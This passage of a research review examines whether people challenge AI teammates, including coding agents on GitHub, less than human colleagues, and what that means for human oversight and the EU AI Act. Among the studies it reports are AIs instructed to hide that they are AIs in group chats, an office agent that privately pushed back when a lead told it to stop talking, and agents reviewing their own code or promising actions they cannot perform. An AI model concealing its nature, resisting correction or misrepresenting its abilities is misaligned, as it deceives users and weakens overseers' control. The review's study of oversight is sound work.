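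Teams with an AI also had one human fewer, so each person had only one other human to answer instead of two. Some of the drop in responsiveness could therefore have happened without the AI. The researchers tried to account for this by using per-student measures, but Graffius points out that smaller groups still have different dynamics. The AI was a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, limited to 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) per message. A more capable model that said less might have had a different effect.

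Other research suggests that the AI's design matters. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), people in online discussions wrote an average of 0.48 replies to other humans when no AI took part, 0.35 when generic AI agents joined, and 0.50 when the agents had distinct personas. The agents also replied to many people whom no one else had answered. In the human-only discussions, 63% of those who posted got no reply, compared with 27% in discussions with generic agents and 21% in those with persona agents. For someone raising an objection, a reply from an AI may be better than none, though it isn't the same as persuading a colleague.

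Some evidence suggests that people correct each other less when they have an AI to consult. *Beyond Information Retrieval* (Zou, 2026) classified what students did as they solved problems in groups. Monitoring and correction made up 5.0% of behaviours in groups with generative AI and 8.1% in the comparison groups. The percentages imply 29 and 47 instances, respectively. The gap was larger for reasoning about solutions, which made up 1.6% of behaviours in the AI groups and 6.1% in the comparison groups. Managing conflict was more common in the AI groups, at 4.5% against 1.7%.

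The students may have left some of the checking to the AI, but the difference in correction was only modestly significant (p = 0.033). The test also treated each behaviour as independent when many came from the same few groups, which makes such results look stronger than they are. The category covers correction in general, so a fall could mean that students corrected the AI less, corrected each other less or had fewer mistakes to correct.

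### Few studies count objections to the AI

Very few studies of group discussion count how often people object to what an AI member says. Zercher and colleagues counted these objections, but made no comparable count for human members. The experiment with Clever Lamarr measured responsiveness and belonging, and Zou measured correction of any kind. For a direct comparison, researchers would need to have an AI and a human member make the same mistakes, then count the objections to each.

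A later study by the Irvine group comes closest to this comparison. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 student teams that worked with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy in weekly sessions. Students used markedly fewer words of assent, such as "yes" and "okay", when replying to the AI than when replying to each other. They also used less social language and fewer exclamation marks. Nixon and colleagues describe the replies to the AI as closer to processing content than to friendly conversation.

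Less assent doesn't necessarily mean more challenge. In some teams Alex Ivy questioned any quick consensus, and in others it encouraged quiet members to speak. Students have less reason to write "yes, I agree" when they answer a "what if" question or accept an invitation to speak than when they reply to a friend's suggestion. The researchers counted words, and a reply with no words of assent might be an objection, an answer or a change of subject.

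In *Out of sync*, students rated the questioning version of the AI as more helpful than the encouraging one in every session. Some called the encouraging version a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". These students were willing to criticise it to the researchers, though they may not have done so in the chat.

People's accounts suggest that an AI is easier to question than a person. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), groups of people discussed ethical problems with several AI agents. Participants said they were cautious about asking another person a follow-up question because it might seem confrontational and affect relationships in the group. When an AI had expressed a similar opinion, they sometimes asked the AI instead. This fits the earlier finding that people feel little social pressure from an AI. It also means that people could challenge each other less because they are challenging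 the AI instead. The person whose opinion prompted the question might never have to defend it, and the AI might give a different answer than that person would have.

The same participants said they read the AI's opinions more carefully, and questioned or refuted them more, when other people were present. An AI may therefore face tougher questions in a meeting than from a manager working alone. But participants reported this afterwards, and in the experiments with teachers and radiologists, what people said about an AI poorly predicted what they did.

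### When nobody knows which member is the AI

All of this assumes that people know which group member is the AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into three-member groups without telling them that AIs might take part. Some groups were all human, and others had one or two AI members. The members chatted by text for ten minutes under the names Kevin, Stuart and Bob, and the AIs had instructions never to reveal what they were.

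Each AI had a supportive or contrarian persona. Supportive AIs encouraged others and looked for consensus, while contrarian AIs questioned assumptions and argued against whatever the group was settling on. Each group ranked items for survival after a crash in the snow, decided what a self-driving car should do in an emergency, or invented a film plot.

Groups of two people and one contrarian AI reported psychological safety 0.67 standard deviations lower than all-human groups did. Psychological safety is the belief that it is safe to take risks in a group, such as admitting a mistake or raising a difficult problem. Raters who didn't know which groups included an AI also scored the quality of these discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower. One supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on psychological safety.

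People felt less safe in discussions with a contrarian AI, and raters thought those discussions were worse, but in the survival task they may have brought people closer to the right answer. That task has an expert solution, and people improved their own rankings by 0.88 standard deviations more after talking to a contrarian AI than after an all-human discussion. Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because people who worked with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human groups. The benefit also didn't extend to the other tasks. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) also compared supportive and contrarian AIs. The AI's persona changed how students argued about moral dilemmas, but few students changed their decisions.

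Yan and colleagues measured what happened when an AI did or didn't challenge people, but not how often people challenged the AI. The fall in psychological safety gives some reason to think that a relentlessly critical AI could make people less willing to challenge anyone, though people can feel uncomfortable and still object.

After the discussion, participants had to say whether each teammate was a human or an AI. They correctly identified only 31% of the AIs and mistook 28% of the humans for AIs, so they could barely tell the two apart. At these rates, someone with one human and one AI teammate who decided that one of them was an AI would be right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The question had probably not occurred to many of the participants during the chat.

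This matters because people can't adjust how readily they challenge an AI if they don't know it is one. The Greek teachers and the managers who reviewed ALEX-3's documents could decide how much to trust an AI. Someone who thinks Kevin is a person can't draw on what they know about AI's typical mistakes, such as inventing plausible facts. They may also hold back an objection to avoid hurting Kevin's feelings. If people treat a hidden AI as a colleague, they will probably challenge it about as much as they would challenge a colleague who wrote the same messages.

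Hidden AIs can also make agreement look stronger than it is. In some of the groups, one person talked with two AIs. Two AIs that run on the same model may in effect give only one opinion, as with the AI clinicians, but here the person had no reason to suspect this.

Disclosing the AI's presence would remove some of these problems, but it might not cancel the effect of the AI's manner. The main effects of the personas remained when Yan and colleagues adjusted for how well each participant could tell AIs from humans. In workplaces where AIs take part unannounced, people might also dismiss a colleague's sound objection because they suspect an AI wrote it.

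### Telling an AI to fix it

People working on something together can challenge a contribution by changing it. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The agent could write and edit text, choose or generate images, and send messages. It could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished ad.

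Teams with an AI made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than human pairs did. This may not mean that people corrected their partner less, because those working with an AI also sent 56% more messages, and a larger share of their messages concerned the work itself, including suggestions and instructions. They also delegated 17% more work to their partner.

A manager who spots a wrong figure in a budget can change it directly, which shows up as an edit, or tell the AI to change it, which shows up as a message. Counting only edits would make it look as if people challenge an AI much less than a colleague, when they may just be correcting it in a different way. But extra messages don't prove that people corrected the AI more, because an instruction such as "write a shorter headline" isn't necessarily a challenge.

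The quality of the ads doesn't settle the question. Teams with an AI wrote better text, so there may have been less to correct. Their images were worse, and delegating more of the work didn't improve them. Each worker in these teams also produced 50% more ads, which may have left less time to polish each one. When Ju and Aral ran the ads on X, with about five million impressions, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

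Teams with an AI also produced ads that were more alike, and the teams that delegated more had less varied ads. This may be because people working with an AI had no second person to disagree with. A human partner brings different experience and may reject an idea the first person likes. If people hand the writing to the same AI instead, they may all end up with similar text. But delegation wasn't randomly assigned, so Ju and Aral can't be sure it caused the similarity.

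Messages between two humans were more likely to build rapport or express concern than messages between a human and an AI. Human pairs who sent more of these messages produced more, but in human-AI pairs, sending more of them was associated with fewer ads and lower quality. People who recognised that their partner was an AI sent fewer of them and concentrated more on the task. This focus makes it easier to give blunt instructions, but the experiment doesn't show whether people were better at noticing when the AI was wrong.

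### An AI teammate in real teams

Experiments like these last minutes or hours, and the people in them usually have no shared history. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that a large technology company put into more than 20 of its teams. Over five months, it joined their chats, commented on documents, reported software bugs and arranged meetings, often unprompted. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, deliberately including both enthusiasts and critics. Some members of the research team had built the agent, but they took no part in the interviews or the analysis.

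The study can't show how often people challenged the agent, because it relied on interviews. The agent's conversations contained more than 41,000 turns, which would be enough to count how often people told it that it was wrong. It would be harder to compare that with how often they told each other the same thing, because colleagues do different work from an AI and make different mistakes.

The interviews show that people challenged the agent, sometimes harshly. One interviewee called it a "talkative intern" and another a "failing apprentice". A third said people would take time to explain things to a junior colleague who needed help, but expected the agent to be useful straight away. Their reaction resembles algorithm aversion and is the opposite of the deference the teachers showed to the AI's harsh marks.

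Much of the trouble came from the agent challenging people when it shouldn't have. It treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it mistook differences between versions of a document for contradictions. One morning, a team arrived to find a string of comments saying things were wrong or needed updating. The developers had to read them all before dismissing them, and one participant said this "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". People who go through this a few times have good reason to stop reading the agent's comments, and may then miss one that is right.

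The agent also interrupted useful disagreement. When people offered different views in a chat, it sometimes suggested that two of them meet to discuss the matter. One participant said that they were "doing fine discussing right here in the chat". Another pointed out that this creates an awkward social obligation, because someone then has to turn down a meeting with a colleague even though neither of them asked for it. The same behaviour sometimes helped, such as when the agent asked two people who were dominating a 1,500-member channel to continue in a side thread. The agent was much better at detecting long conversations than at judging whether they were worthwhile.

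In one team, an engineering lead publicly told the agent to "stop talking". The agent replied in a private message that, as a team member, it would prefer to receive such feedback in private. The lead was impressed and showed the message to the team, and one colleague concluded that the agent "has a feeling". A participant in the experiment on moral dilemmas had asked what an AI could do to someone who disagreed with it. This agent could complain, and some of the people who read its complaint thought the complaint was reasonable.

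## Do software developers review an AI's code less closely than a colleague's?

Software teams, unlike most workplaces, keep a record of how often colleagues question each other's work. A developer who wants to change a shared code base opens a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add, remove or alter. Other developers can ask about particular lines, suggest different code or object to the change. The author replies and revises, and eventually someone merges the change or closes the request. Anyone can read these exchanges for public projects on GitHub, the best-known site for hosting code.

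AI agents now open pull requests in the same projects as human developers, often under their own accounts, and the same people review both. Code review has therefore become the largest record of people checking AI and human work side by side. The reviewers are checking real work, where missing a bug has consequences. But nobody attributes the same code to both an AI and a human, as the researchers did with the teachers' marks and the managers' documents, and nobody knows how many errors the code contained.

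### Reviewers turn up as often but write less

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular GitHub projects. About 61% of them received no recorded review. This figure can't show whether AI code gets less review than human code, because it has no human comparison and some of these projects may rarely review anybody's changes.

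The researchers then looked only at projects that had pull requests from both AI agents and people. In these projects, 29% of the AI agents' pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the human ones. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows who reviewed the 9,616 AI and 5,574 human pull requests.

| | Opened by an AI | Opened by a person |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
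| Reviewed only by AI | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by both people and AI | 24% | 14% |
| Reviewed only by people | 6% | 17% |
| Any human involvement | 30% | 31% |
| Human review comments per pull request | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Human instructions to an AI agent per pull request | 0.17 | 0.01 |

When people took part in a pull request, they left an average of 1.4 review comments if it came from an AI and 2.4 if it came from a person. They took part about equally often in both kinds, in 2,896 AI pull requests and 1,718 human ones. AI pull requests were more likely to get a review, but only because other AI systems reviewed more of them.

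So people took part about as often but wrote less. But Duma and colleagues defined "review comment" broadly. They used text rules to pick out instructions to AI agents and commands to automated tools, then put everything else into one category. It includes detailed criticism of the code's design, but also "thanks", "done" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). They had tried to separate substantive comments from procedural ones, but the two overlapped too much. An "lgtm" from a reviewer who hasn't read the code therefore counts the same as a comment that identifies a security hole.

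Instructions made up 26% of people's comments on AI pull requests and under 2% of their comments on human ones. Some were requests to run a test, which aren't challenges, but others told the agent to fix a fault. In the advertising experiment by Ju and Aral, people working with an AI made fewer edits and sent more messages, and reviewers may be doing something similar here. If all the instructions counted as review comments, the averages would be 0.60 per AI pull request and 0.75 per human one, which would halve the gap.

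Part of the remaining gap could come from replies by the developers who opened the pull requests, who often write "done" or "thanks" to a reviewer. Duma and colleagues describe removing comments by bots, but not these replies. If the count includes them, human pull requests will seem to attract more human comments simply because their authors are human, since an AI author's "done" would count as an AI comment.

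The record also doesn't capture silent reading, so if a maintainer read every line of a change and merged it without commenting, the researchers had to class it as unreviewed.

### Longer conversations about AI code

A larger dataset seems to show the opposite. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations, each attached to a particular block of changed code, from 300 open-source projects. They report that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code.

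An AI reviewer started most of the 278,790 conversations, so they aren't part of this comparison. The 11.8% difference comes from comparing 6,519 conversations that people started about an AI's code with 116,874 that they started about another person's. Conversations about another person's code averaged 1.76 comments, so those about an AI's code must have averaged about 1.97, which is roughly one extra comment for every five conversations.

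The count includes the author's replies, and AI agents reply often. About two thirds of the conversations about AI code continued with a comment from an agent, while only about half of those about human code went beyond one comment. Some of the extra length is also wasted effort. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one. The reviewer eventually wrote that they wished it would say so "before you offer to do something that you cannot do".

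These results don't contradict those of Duma and colleagues. The dataset includes only conversations in which somebody commented, so it can't show how many pull requests received no comments. Developers could easily comment on fewer lines of an AI's code and still have longer exchanges about the lines they do comment on.

Reviewers' opening comments are more revealing than the length of the conversations. With human code, 31% of these comments mainly asked for clarification, such as why the author had removed something, compared with 17% for AI code. Reviewers were also nearly three times as likely to suggest a change to an AI without asking a question or pointing out a weakness (33% of comments, against 12%). They seem less likely to assume that an AI had reasons for its choices, and more likely to just tell it what to change.

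Giving an AI instructions instead of asking it questions could weaken challenge. A question such as "why did you remove this check?" can reveal that the author misunderstood the task, but an instruction to put the check back would not. An AI's answer may be less informative, though, because the AI can give a fluent reason that had nothing to do with how it wrote the code. The researchers used a language model to sort the comments, and its labels closely matched a person's on a sample of 383.

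Zhong and colleagues also report that 48% of conversations about human code led to a related code change after the first round of human comments, compared with 18% for AI code. Among conversations that had finished by that point, about half led to a change, whether the code was written by a human or an AI. The overall figure for AI code is lower because two thirds of its conversations were unfinished, with the agent about to reply, so the gap doesn't show that reviewers' objections to AI code are less effective.

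### A gap that depends on the weighting

The most recent GitHub data come from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, in which Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) use them to argue for auditing whether developers understand the code they accept. They studied 2,135 code bases from AI companies and other organisations with AI projects. For each merged pull request, they checked whether anyone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

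From October 2025 to June 2026, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was lower every month for those with signs of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But these rates pool pull requests from all projects, so a project that merges thousands counts far more than one that merges dozens. When the researchers weighted each project by its number of active contributors, the gap disappeared. In June 2026, for example, the pooled rates were 79% for pull requests without signs of AI use and 71% for those with them, while both weighted rates were 78%.

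An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a large project with 50 contributors reviews 80% of its pull requests, whether or not they involve AI, and merges 900 without AI and 100 with it. A small project with five contributors reviews 50% of its pull requests and merges 100 of each kind. Together, they review 770 of the 1,000 pull requests without AI (77%) and 130 of the 200 with AI (65%). The gap is 12 points, although neither project treats AI code differently. Weighting each project's review rate by its number of contributors gives about 77% for both kinds.

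Both averages are valid. The pooled one shows that a larger share of AI code than of other code enters these projects without a human review. The weighted one is closer to this report's subject because it better reflects whether the typical developer's project reviews AI code less, and it gives little sign of that. However, the 95% interval for the weighted AI rate in June runs from 73% to 82%, so there could still be a real gap of a few points.

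The projects where code gets the least review may simply be the ones that adopted AI fastest. Bodkin and colleagues saw an extreme version of this among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. By June 2026, people reviewed only 20% of these accounts' pull requests, but the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were common. The researchers also defined the group by volume, not by AI use.

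Reviewers also left fewer comments per line of code over time, both on pull requests with detected AI use and on those without it. In early 2024, they left about 4.0 comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on pull requests without detected AI use and 1.4 on those with it. Regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code by then, and the number of review comments had not grown as quickly.

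Comments per line can make AI code look neglected because AI pull requests are bigger. For April to June 2026, multiplying the monthly comment rates by the amount of code gives about 1.2 comments on each pull request that a person reviewed with AI use and 1.1 without. The AI pull requests averaged about 760 changed lines and the others about 600, so reviewers left about as many comments on each AI pull request, but over more code.

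That is quite different from the 1.4 and 2.4 comments that Duma and colleagues' tables imply. Part of the reason may be that Bodkin and colleagues counted only line-by-line comments on merged pull requests and left out authors' replies to their reviewers. Their AI group also includes code that developers wrote with an AI tool and submitted under their own names, whereas Duma and colleagues studied pull requests from AI agents. Reviewers might talk to a colleague who used an AI much as they would to any other colleague.

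That difference in definition also affects which code counts as human in each comparison. Developers often leave no trace when they use AI, so Bodkin and colleagues treat their estimate that 17% of pull requests involved AI as a minimum. If AI helped write much of the "human" code, the comparisons will understate any real difference in how people review the two.

### Less scrutiny or better code?

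If fewer comments on an AI's pull requests is a real pattern and not an accident of counting, it has at least two possible explanations. Reviewers may be catching a smaller share of the problems, or the code may contain fewer problems. Imagine that a human pull request contains four problems on average and reviewers catch 60% of them, writing one comment about each, for an average of 2.4 comments. Reviewers would leave about 1.4 comments on an AI's pull request if it also contained four problems and they caught only 36% of them, which would be a serious failure of review. They would leave the same number if they were as careful as ever and still caught 60%, but the pull request contained only 2.4 problems.

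Telling these apart would require planting errors or tracing bugs found later to the reviews that missed them, and none of these three analyses did either. Duma and colleagues also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. If teams give agents routine jobs, such as updating a list of dependencies, those pull requests would need less discussion whoever wrote them.

AI reviewers make the count even harder to interpret. Among pull requests that people helped review, an AI also commented on 81% of those written by an AI and 46% of those written by a person. If the AI reviewer has already listed the faults, the human may have little to add. Or the human may assume that the AI has found everything, which is automation bias. Some of these AI comments may also come from the agent that wrote the code, either replying or checking its own work. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations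 in which an AI began the review of AI-written code, and in 94% of them the reviewer was the agent that had written the code.

People can end up reviewing their own work in a similar way. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a new feature, and the agent opens the pull request under its own account. If the developer then comments on it, GitHub shows a human reviewing an AI's code. If the developer had written the feature by hand and checked it, that check would not have been recorded as a review. A 30% rate of human involvement in AI pull requests could therefore include many checks by the person who requested the work, and correspondingly fewer by independent colleagues.

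### What reviewers say they check

Developers' accounts suggest one reason they might write fewer comments on AI code without checking it less closely. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Half said they had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. Each respondent answered the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI.

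Developers said they trusted the AI's code less from the start. About 65% gave it a lower initial rating than a person's code, and 11% gave it a higher one. For human pull requests, 53% reported high or very high trust, compared with 16% for AI ones. And 61% said they needed more evidence before approving an AI's work.

The researchers also asked what most often convinces a reviewer that they have checked enough to approve. For human code, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behaviour (41%), then being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves (29%). For AI code the order reversed, with 55% relying on their own reasoning and 24% on tests. Several respondents said that an AI's tests could be superficial. For example, if an AI misunderstood the task when it wrote both the code and the tests, the tests might pass because they share the code's mistake.

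When checking complicated logic, 53% of respondents said they sometimes trust a human author's reasoning, but only 15% said they trust an AI's output if the tests pass. More of them run or inspect the tests for AI code than for human code (65% against 52%), and more rewrite part of the logic to see whether they get the same result (21% against 11%). Fewer ask for clarification (50% against 71%), which fits what Zhong and colleagues saw in the conversations. Respondents reported about the same number of different checks for both kinds of code.

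The reviewers also ranked eight activities by how much time they take. Running the program ranked higher for AI code than for human code, and writing feedback ranked lower. If the rankings reflect how they work, the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely they review an AI's code. A developer may spend an hour running an agent's code and leave only an approval on GitHub. Six comments on a new colleague's code may take just ten minutes to write if they explain the project's conventions. The rankings are relative, so they can't show whether reviewers spend more time on AI code in total.

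If one part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time, 44% of respondents said they would block an AI's pull request until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19% for a person's. They were also about twice as likely to stop reviewing an AI's pull request as a person's because it was unclear who was responsible for it (29% against 15%). One respondent said that with AI code "there's no author intent to appeal to", so they have to work out for themselves whether something that looks odd is a mistake.

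All this suggests that developers challenge AI code more than human code, but the developers were describing their own behaviour. In earlier experiments, doctors and teachers were sceptical of AI but still followed it about as much as they followed a person, or more. Respondents may also have exaggerated a difference they thought they ought to feel, because the survey's introduction announced the comparison between AI and human code, and the question about AI always came second, on the same page as the one about people. They didn't exaggerate on every point, since half gave the same reason for approving both kinds of code, and weak tests stopped them from approving each kind equally often.

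### Who pays for the checking?

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) use the same survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* to argue that AI has upset an informal bargain in which authors traditionally worked to make a change clear and reviewers worked to read it. With an agent, someone can produce a plausible change in minutes without understanding it, and the reviewer has to work out what it is for, whether it fits the project and who will maintain it. The researchers call this missing work "reviewability debt".

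Of the respondents, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects, and 58% described the increase as moderate or significant. They were open to AI contributions in principle, and were willing to review one if it was limited in scope, was explained in terms of the project, and came with more evidence than a pass on the automated tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these things, they were more likely to postpone the review, send it to someone else, inspect the code as an auditor would, or reject the contribution.

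A pull request classed as unreviewed may therefore still have been challenged. A reviewer who closes an agent's 2,000-line change without reading it leaves no comments but has refused the change, which is about as strong as a challenge can be. Duma and colleagues would count that pull request as unreviewed, along with one that a maintainer merges without reading, although only the merged one lets unchecked code in. Bodkin and colleagues avoid this problem by including only merged pull requests.

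Reviewers also want to know which parts an AI wrote. Rahman and colleagues asked them to choose the two most useful things an author could supply. For AI pull requests, 36% chose a summary of what was generated and what was edited by hand, and 34% chose a statement that the author can explain and maintain the change. For human pull requests, the figures were 12% and 16%. Some projects have begun to write such requirements into their rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, which examined the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and found that 118 had a policy on AI. About half of the policies required contributors to disclose AI use, and three quarters required some human involvement.

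### Changing only the label on the code

A rule requiring disclosure of AI-written code is based on the assumption that reviewers will use the information well. Labelling experiments can test this by showing reviewers the same code with different labels, so that differences in size, difficulty and quality don't affect the comparison.

In the 2020 study *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students as they reviewed pull requests supposedly written by a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the pull requests labeled as machine-written slightly less often. But the study predates modern coding agents, and the supposed machine was an automated repair tool, which had a much narrower job.

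Tang and colleagues (2024) had 28 students check and repair short pieces of code written by a language model, and disclosed its origin only in some cases. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), students who knew searched and verified more, which gave them more information for the repairs but also increased their mental workload. This is good evidence that telling people an AI wrote the code can make them check it more carefully. It doesn't show that they would have checked a named colleague's code less, because the comparison was with code whose origin wasn't disclosed, and some students may have guessed that an AI wrote it.

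*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) most closely matches this report's question. In that experiment, 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to one part of it. The researchers labelled the revision as a person's or an AI's and made the surrounding code simple or complex. They also accounted for whether the revision was correct, to measure overreliance and underreliance separately.

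Labeling a revision as the AI's had no statistically supported effect on whether participants accepted wrong revisions or rejected correct ones. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. If half of the participants judged a wrong revision, about 96 would have done so under each label. An experiment of that size would reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, but would usually miss one of five or ten. Deciding whether to accept one suggested revision is also a much smaller task than reviewing an agent's entire pull request.

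People did accept more wrong revisions when the code was harder to follow, and there was no clear sign that this depended on the label. In the projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, AI pull requests were about a quarter larger than others. Of the survey respondents who found AI code harder to approve, 27% complained that it was needlessly complex, duplicated existing code or was hard to maintain. Reviewers could therefore let more of an AI's mistakes through even if they review its code just as they would review the same code from a colleague.

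## What does weaker challenge do to human oversight?

Many employers let an AI teammate do important work only if a person approves it. For example, a developer merges the AI's code, or a manager signs its budget. This approval is a common form of human oversight, which lets people understand, check, correct and stop what an AI system does. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can undermine this oversight, because people who rely too heavily on a system lose meaningful control over it.

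An approver is useful only if they reject flawed work more often than sound work. A manager who signs every draft only adds delay, and one who sends back every tenth draft regardless of quality also creates extra work.

### What an approver needs

To reject drafts that contain errors, a manager needs the ability to spot the errors, enough time to look for them, the authority to reject a draft, and a reason to use that authority. Working with an AI teammate can affect all four.

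A manager whose AI teammate drafts the budget every year sees only the finished document, and may gradually lose the knowledge needed to notice a wrong figure. Someone who builds the budget in a spreadsheet handles every figure and will probably remember what travel cost last year. New staff who rely on the AI may never acquire that knowledge. In interviews for *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), a physician said the AI tools were too opaque to help her early in her training. She learned to use them only after developing her own judgement in other ways.

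An AI teammate can also leave people less time to check its work. It produces drafts faster than people can read them, and a firm that counts it as a member of staff may plan as if those drafts were finished.

Human authority over an AI is clearest when the AI reports to the person who approves its work, as ALEX-3 did in the organisation chart experiment. It is less clear when the AI belongs to another department, and weakest when the AI assigns the work.

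Working with an AI teammate could make people either more or less willing to reject its work. Rejecting an AI's draft should be easier because it doesn't embarrass a colleague. But in firms that list AI on their organizational charts, managers took less responsibility for an AI employee's documents than for a tool's, and people who expect someone else to take the blame have less reason to check closely.

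Telling people that they are accountable may not fix this. Mosier, Skitka and Heers varied how accountable pilots of highly automated aircraft were for their performance on simulated flights, and found that it made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers could not assign that feeling at random, so these pilots may already have been more careful people.

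The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming evidence that had not been there. An employer who asks approvers afterwards what they checked may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

### How many flawed drafts get through?

Some invented figures show how much weaker challenge could matter. Suppose a department's AI produces 1,000 drafts a week and 5% of them contain a serious flaw. The number of flawed drafts that get past the reviewers is:

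flawed drafts passed = drafts × share flawed × (1 − share of flaws caught)

If reviewers catch half of the 50 flawed drafts, 25 pass. Suppose they challenge the AI less and their catch rate falls to 42%, a relative drop of 16%, which is about as large as the fall in F1 scores among managers in firms that list AI. Then 29 flawed drafts pass. But the AI may also let the department produce four times as many drafts.

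| | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 42% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drafts a week | 25 flawed drafts pass | 29 flawed drafts pass |
| 4,000 drafts a week | 100 flawed drafts pass | 116 flawed drafts pass |

On its own, the weaker checking adds four flawed drafts a week, while the extra volume adds 75. The department might still consider this worthwhile, because it also gets 3,000 more drafts and the share that are flawed after review depends only on the checking, not on the volume. That would be reasonable for internal memos, but less so for loan decisions, where each flawed draft may harm someone.

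The table assumes that reviewers can keep up with the number of drafts. Five people who each review for 35 hours a week have about ten minutes per draft when there are 1,000 a week, but less than three when there are 4,000. If they still spend ten minutes on each draft they read, and sign the other 3,000 unread, they will catch 25 of the 200 flawed drafts and pass 175. If they also defer to the AI, and so catch 42% of the flaws in the drafts they read instead of 50%, they will pass 179. A programme that removed all of this deference would then help them catch four more flawed drafts a week.

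Code review is already falling behind in software teams. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) describes review as the next bottleneck as AI speeds up coding. In the GitHub projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, review comments grew more slowly than the amount of code.

A better AI can offset the extra volume. If only 1.25% of its drafts were flawed, 4,000 drafts would contain the same 50 flawed ones as before. But reviewers would still have less time for each draft, and would read about 80 drafts for every flawed one instead of 20. They may well pay less attention when they find flaws so rarely.

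### Does a second reviewer help?

One remedy is to have two people check each draft. Suppose there are again 50 flawed drafts, and each reviewer independently catches half of the flaws. On average, the first reviewer misses 25 and the second catches half of those, so 12.5 flawed drafts pass.

But people who know that someone else will check may look less closely. If each reviewer relies on the other and catches only 30% of the flaws, 24.5 of the 50 flawed drafts pass (50 × 0.7 × 0.7). That is about as many as with one careful reviewer, even though two people review each draft.

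Two reviewers can also miss the same flaws when neither relies on the other. Suppose 25 of 50 flawed drafts have flaws that are easy to see, and the other 25 have flaws that are hard to see. Each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which is half overall. Together, they let through an average of 0.25 easy ones and 20.25 hard ones, for a total of 20.5. The second reviewer therefore stops 4.5 flawed drafts on average, instead of the 12.5 expected if each reviewer had an independent 50% chance of catching every flaw.

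*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used flight simulations to compare people working alone with two-person crews. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automated aid failed to announce, and to follow its false instructions when other information contradicted them. Solo students in the 1999 experiment missed 41% of the unannounced problems. If two people each missed problems at that rate independently, both would miss only about 17% of them. In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported that automation bias also persisted in crews of professional pilots.

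These results don't show whether the crew members relied on each other or both relied on the aid. An employer could help by having them check separately if they relied on each other, but this would achieve little if both trusted the aid. The results also can't show whether crews would have been more critical of the same instructions from a human, because the comparison was between one person and two.

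The crew results are discouraging for managers who respond to an AI employee's work by asking for another review. The request could lead managers to think the next reader will find the errors, while that reader assumes the managers already have.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An AI that drafts an internal travel budget would not normally be one. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the requirement. The provider, which is usually the company that developed the system, must supply it in a form that enables overseers to:

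- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed it in July 2026, less than a month before it was due to take effect for many systems. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

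The article directly addresses an overseer's ability to see errors and authority to act on them. It doesn't specify how much time an overseer should have for each case, so a person could have a working stop button but too little time to review each decision. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects system design and the context of use as causes of automation bias. A provider can explain a system's weaknesses, but the customer decides whether to give the system a job title or cut the number of people who check its work.

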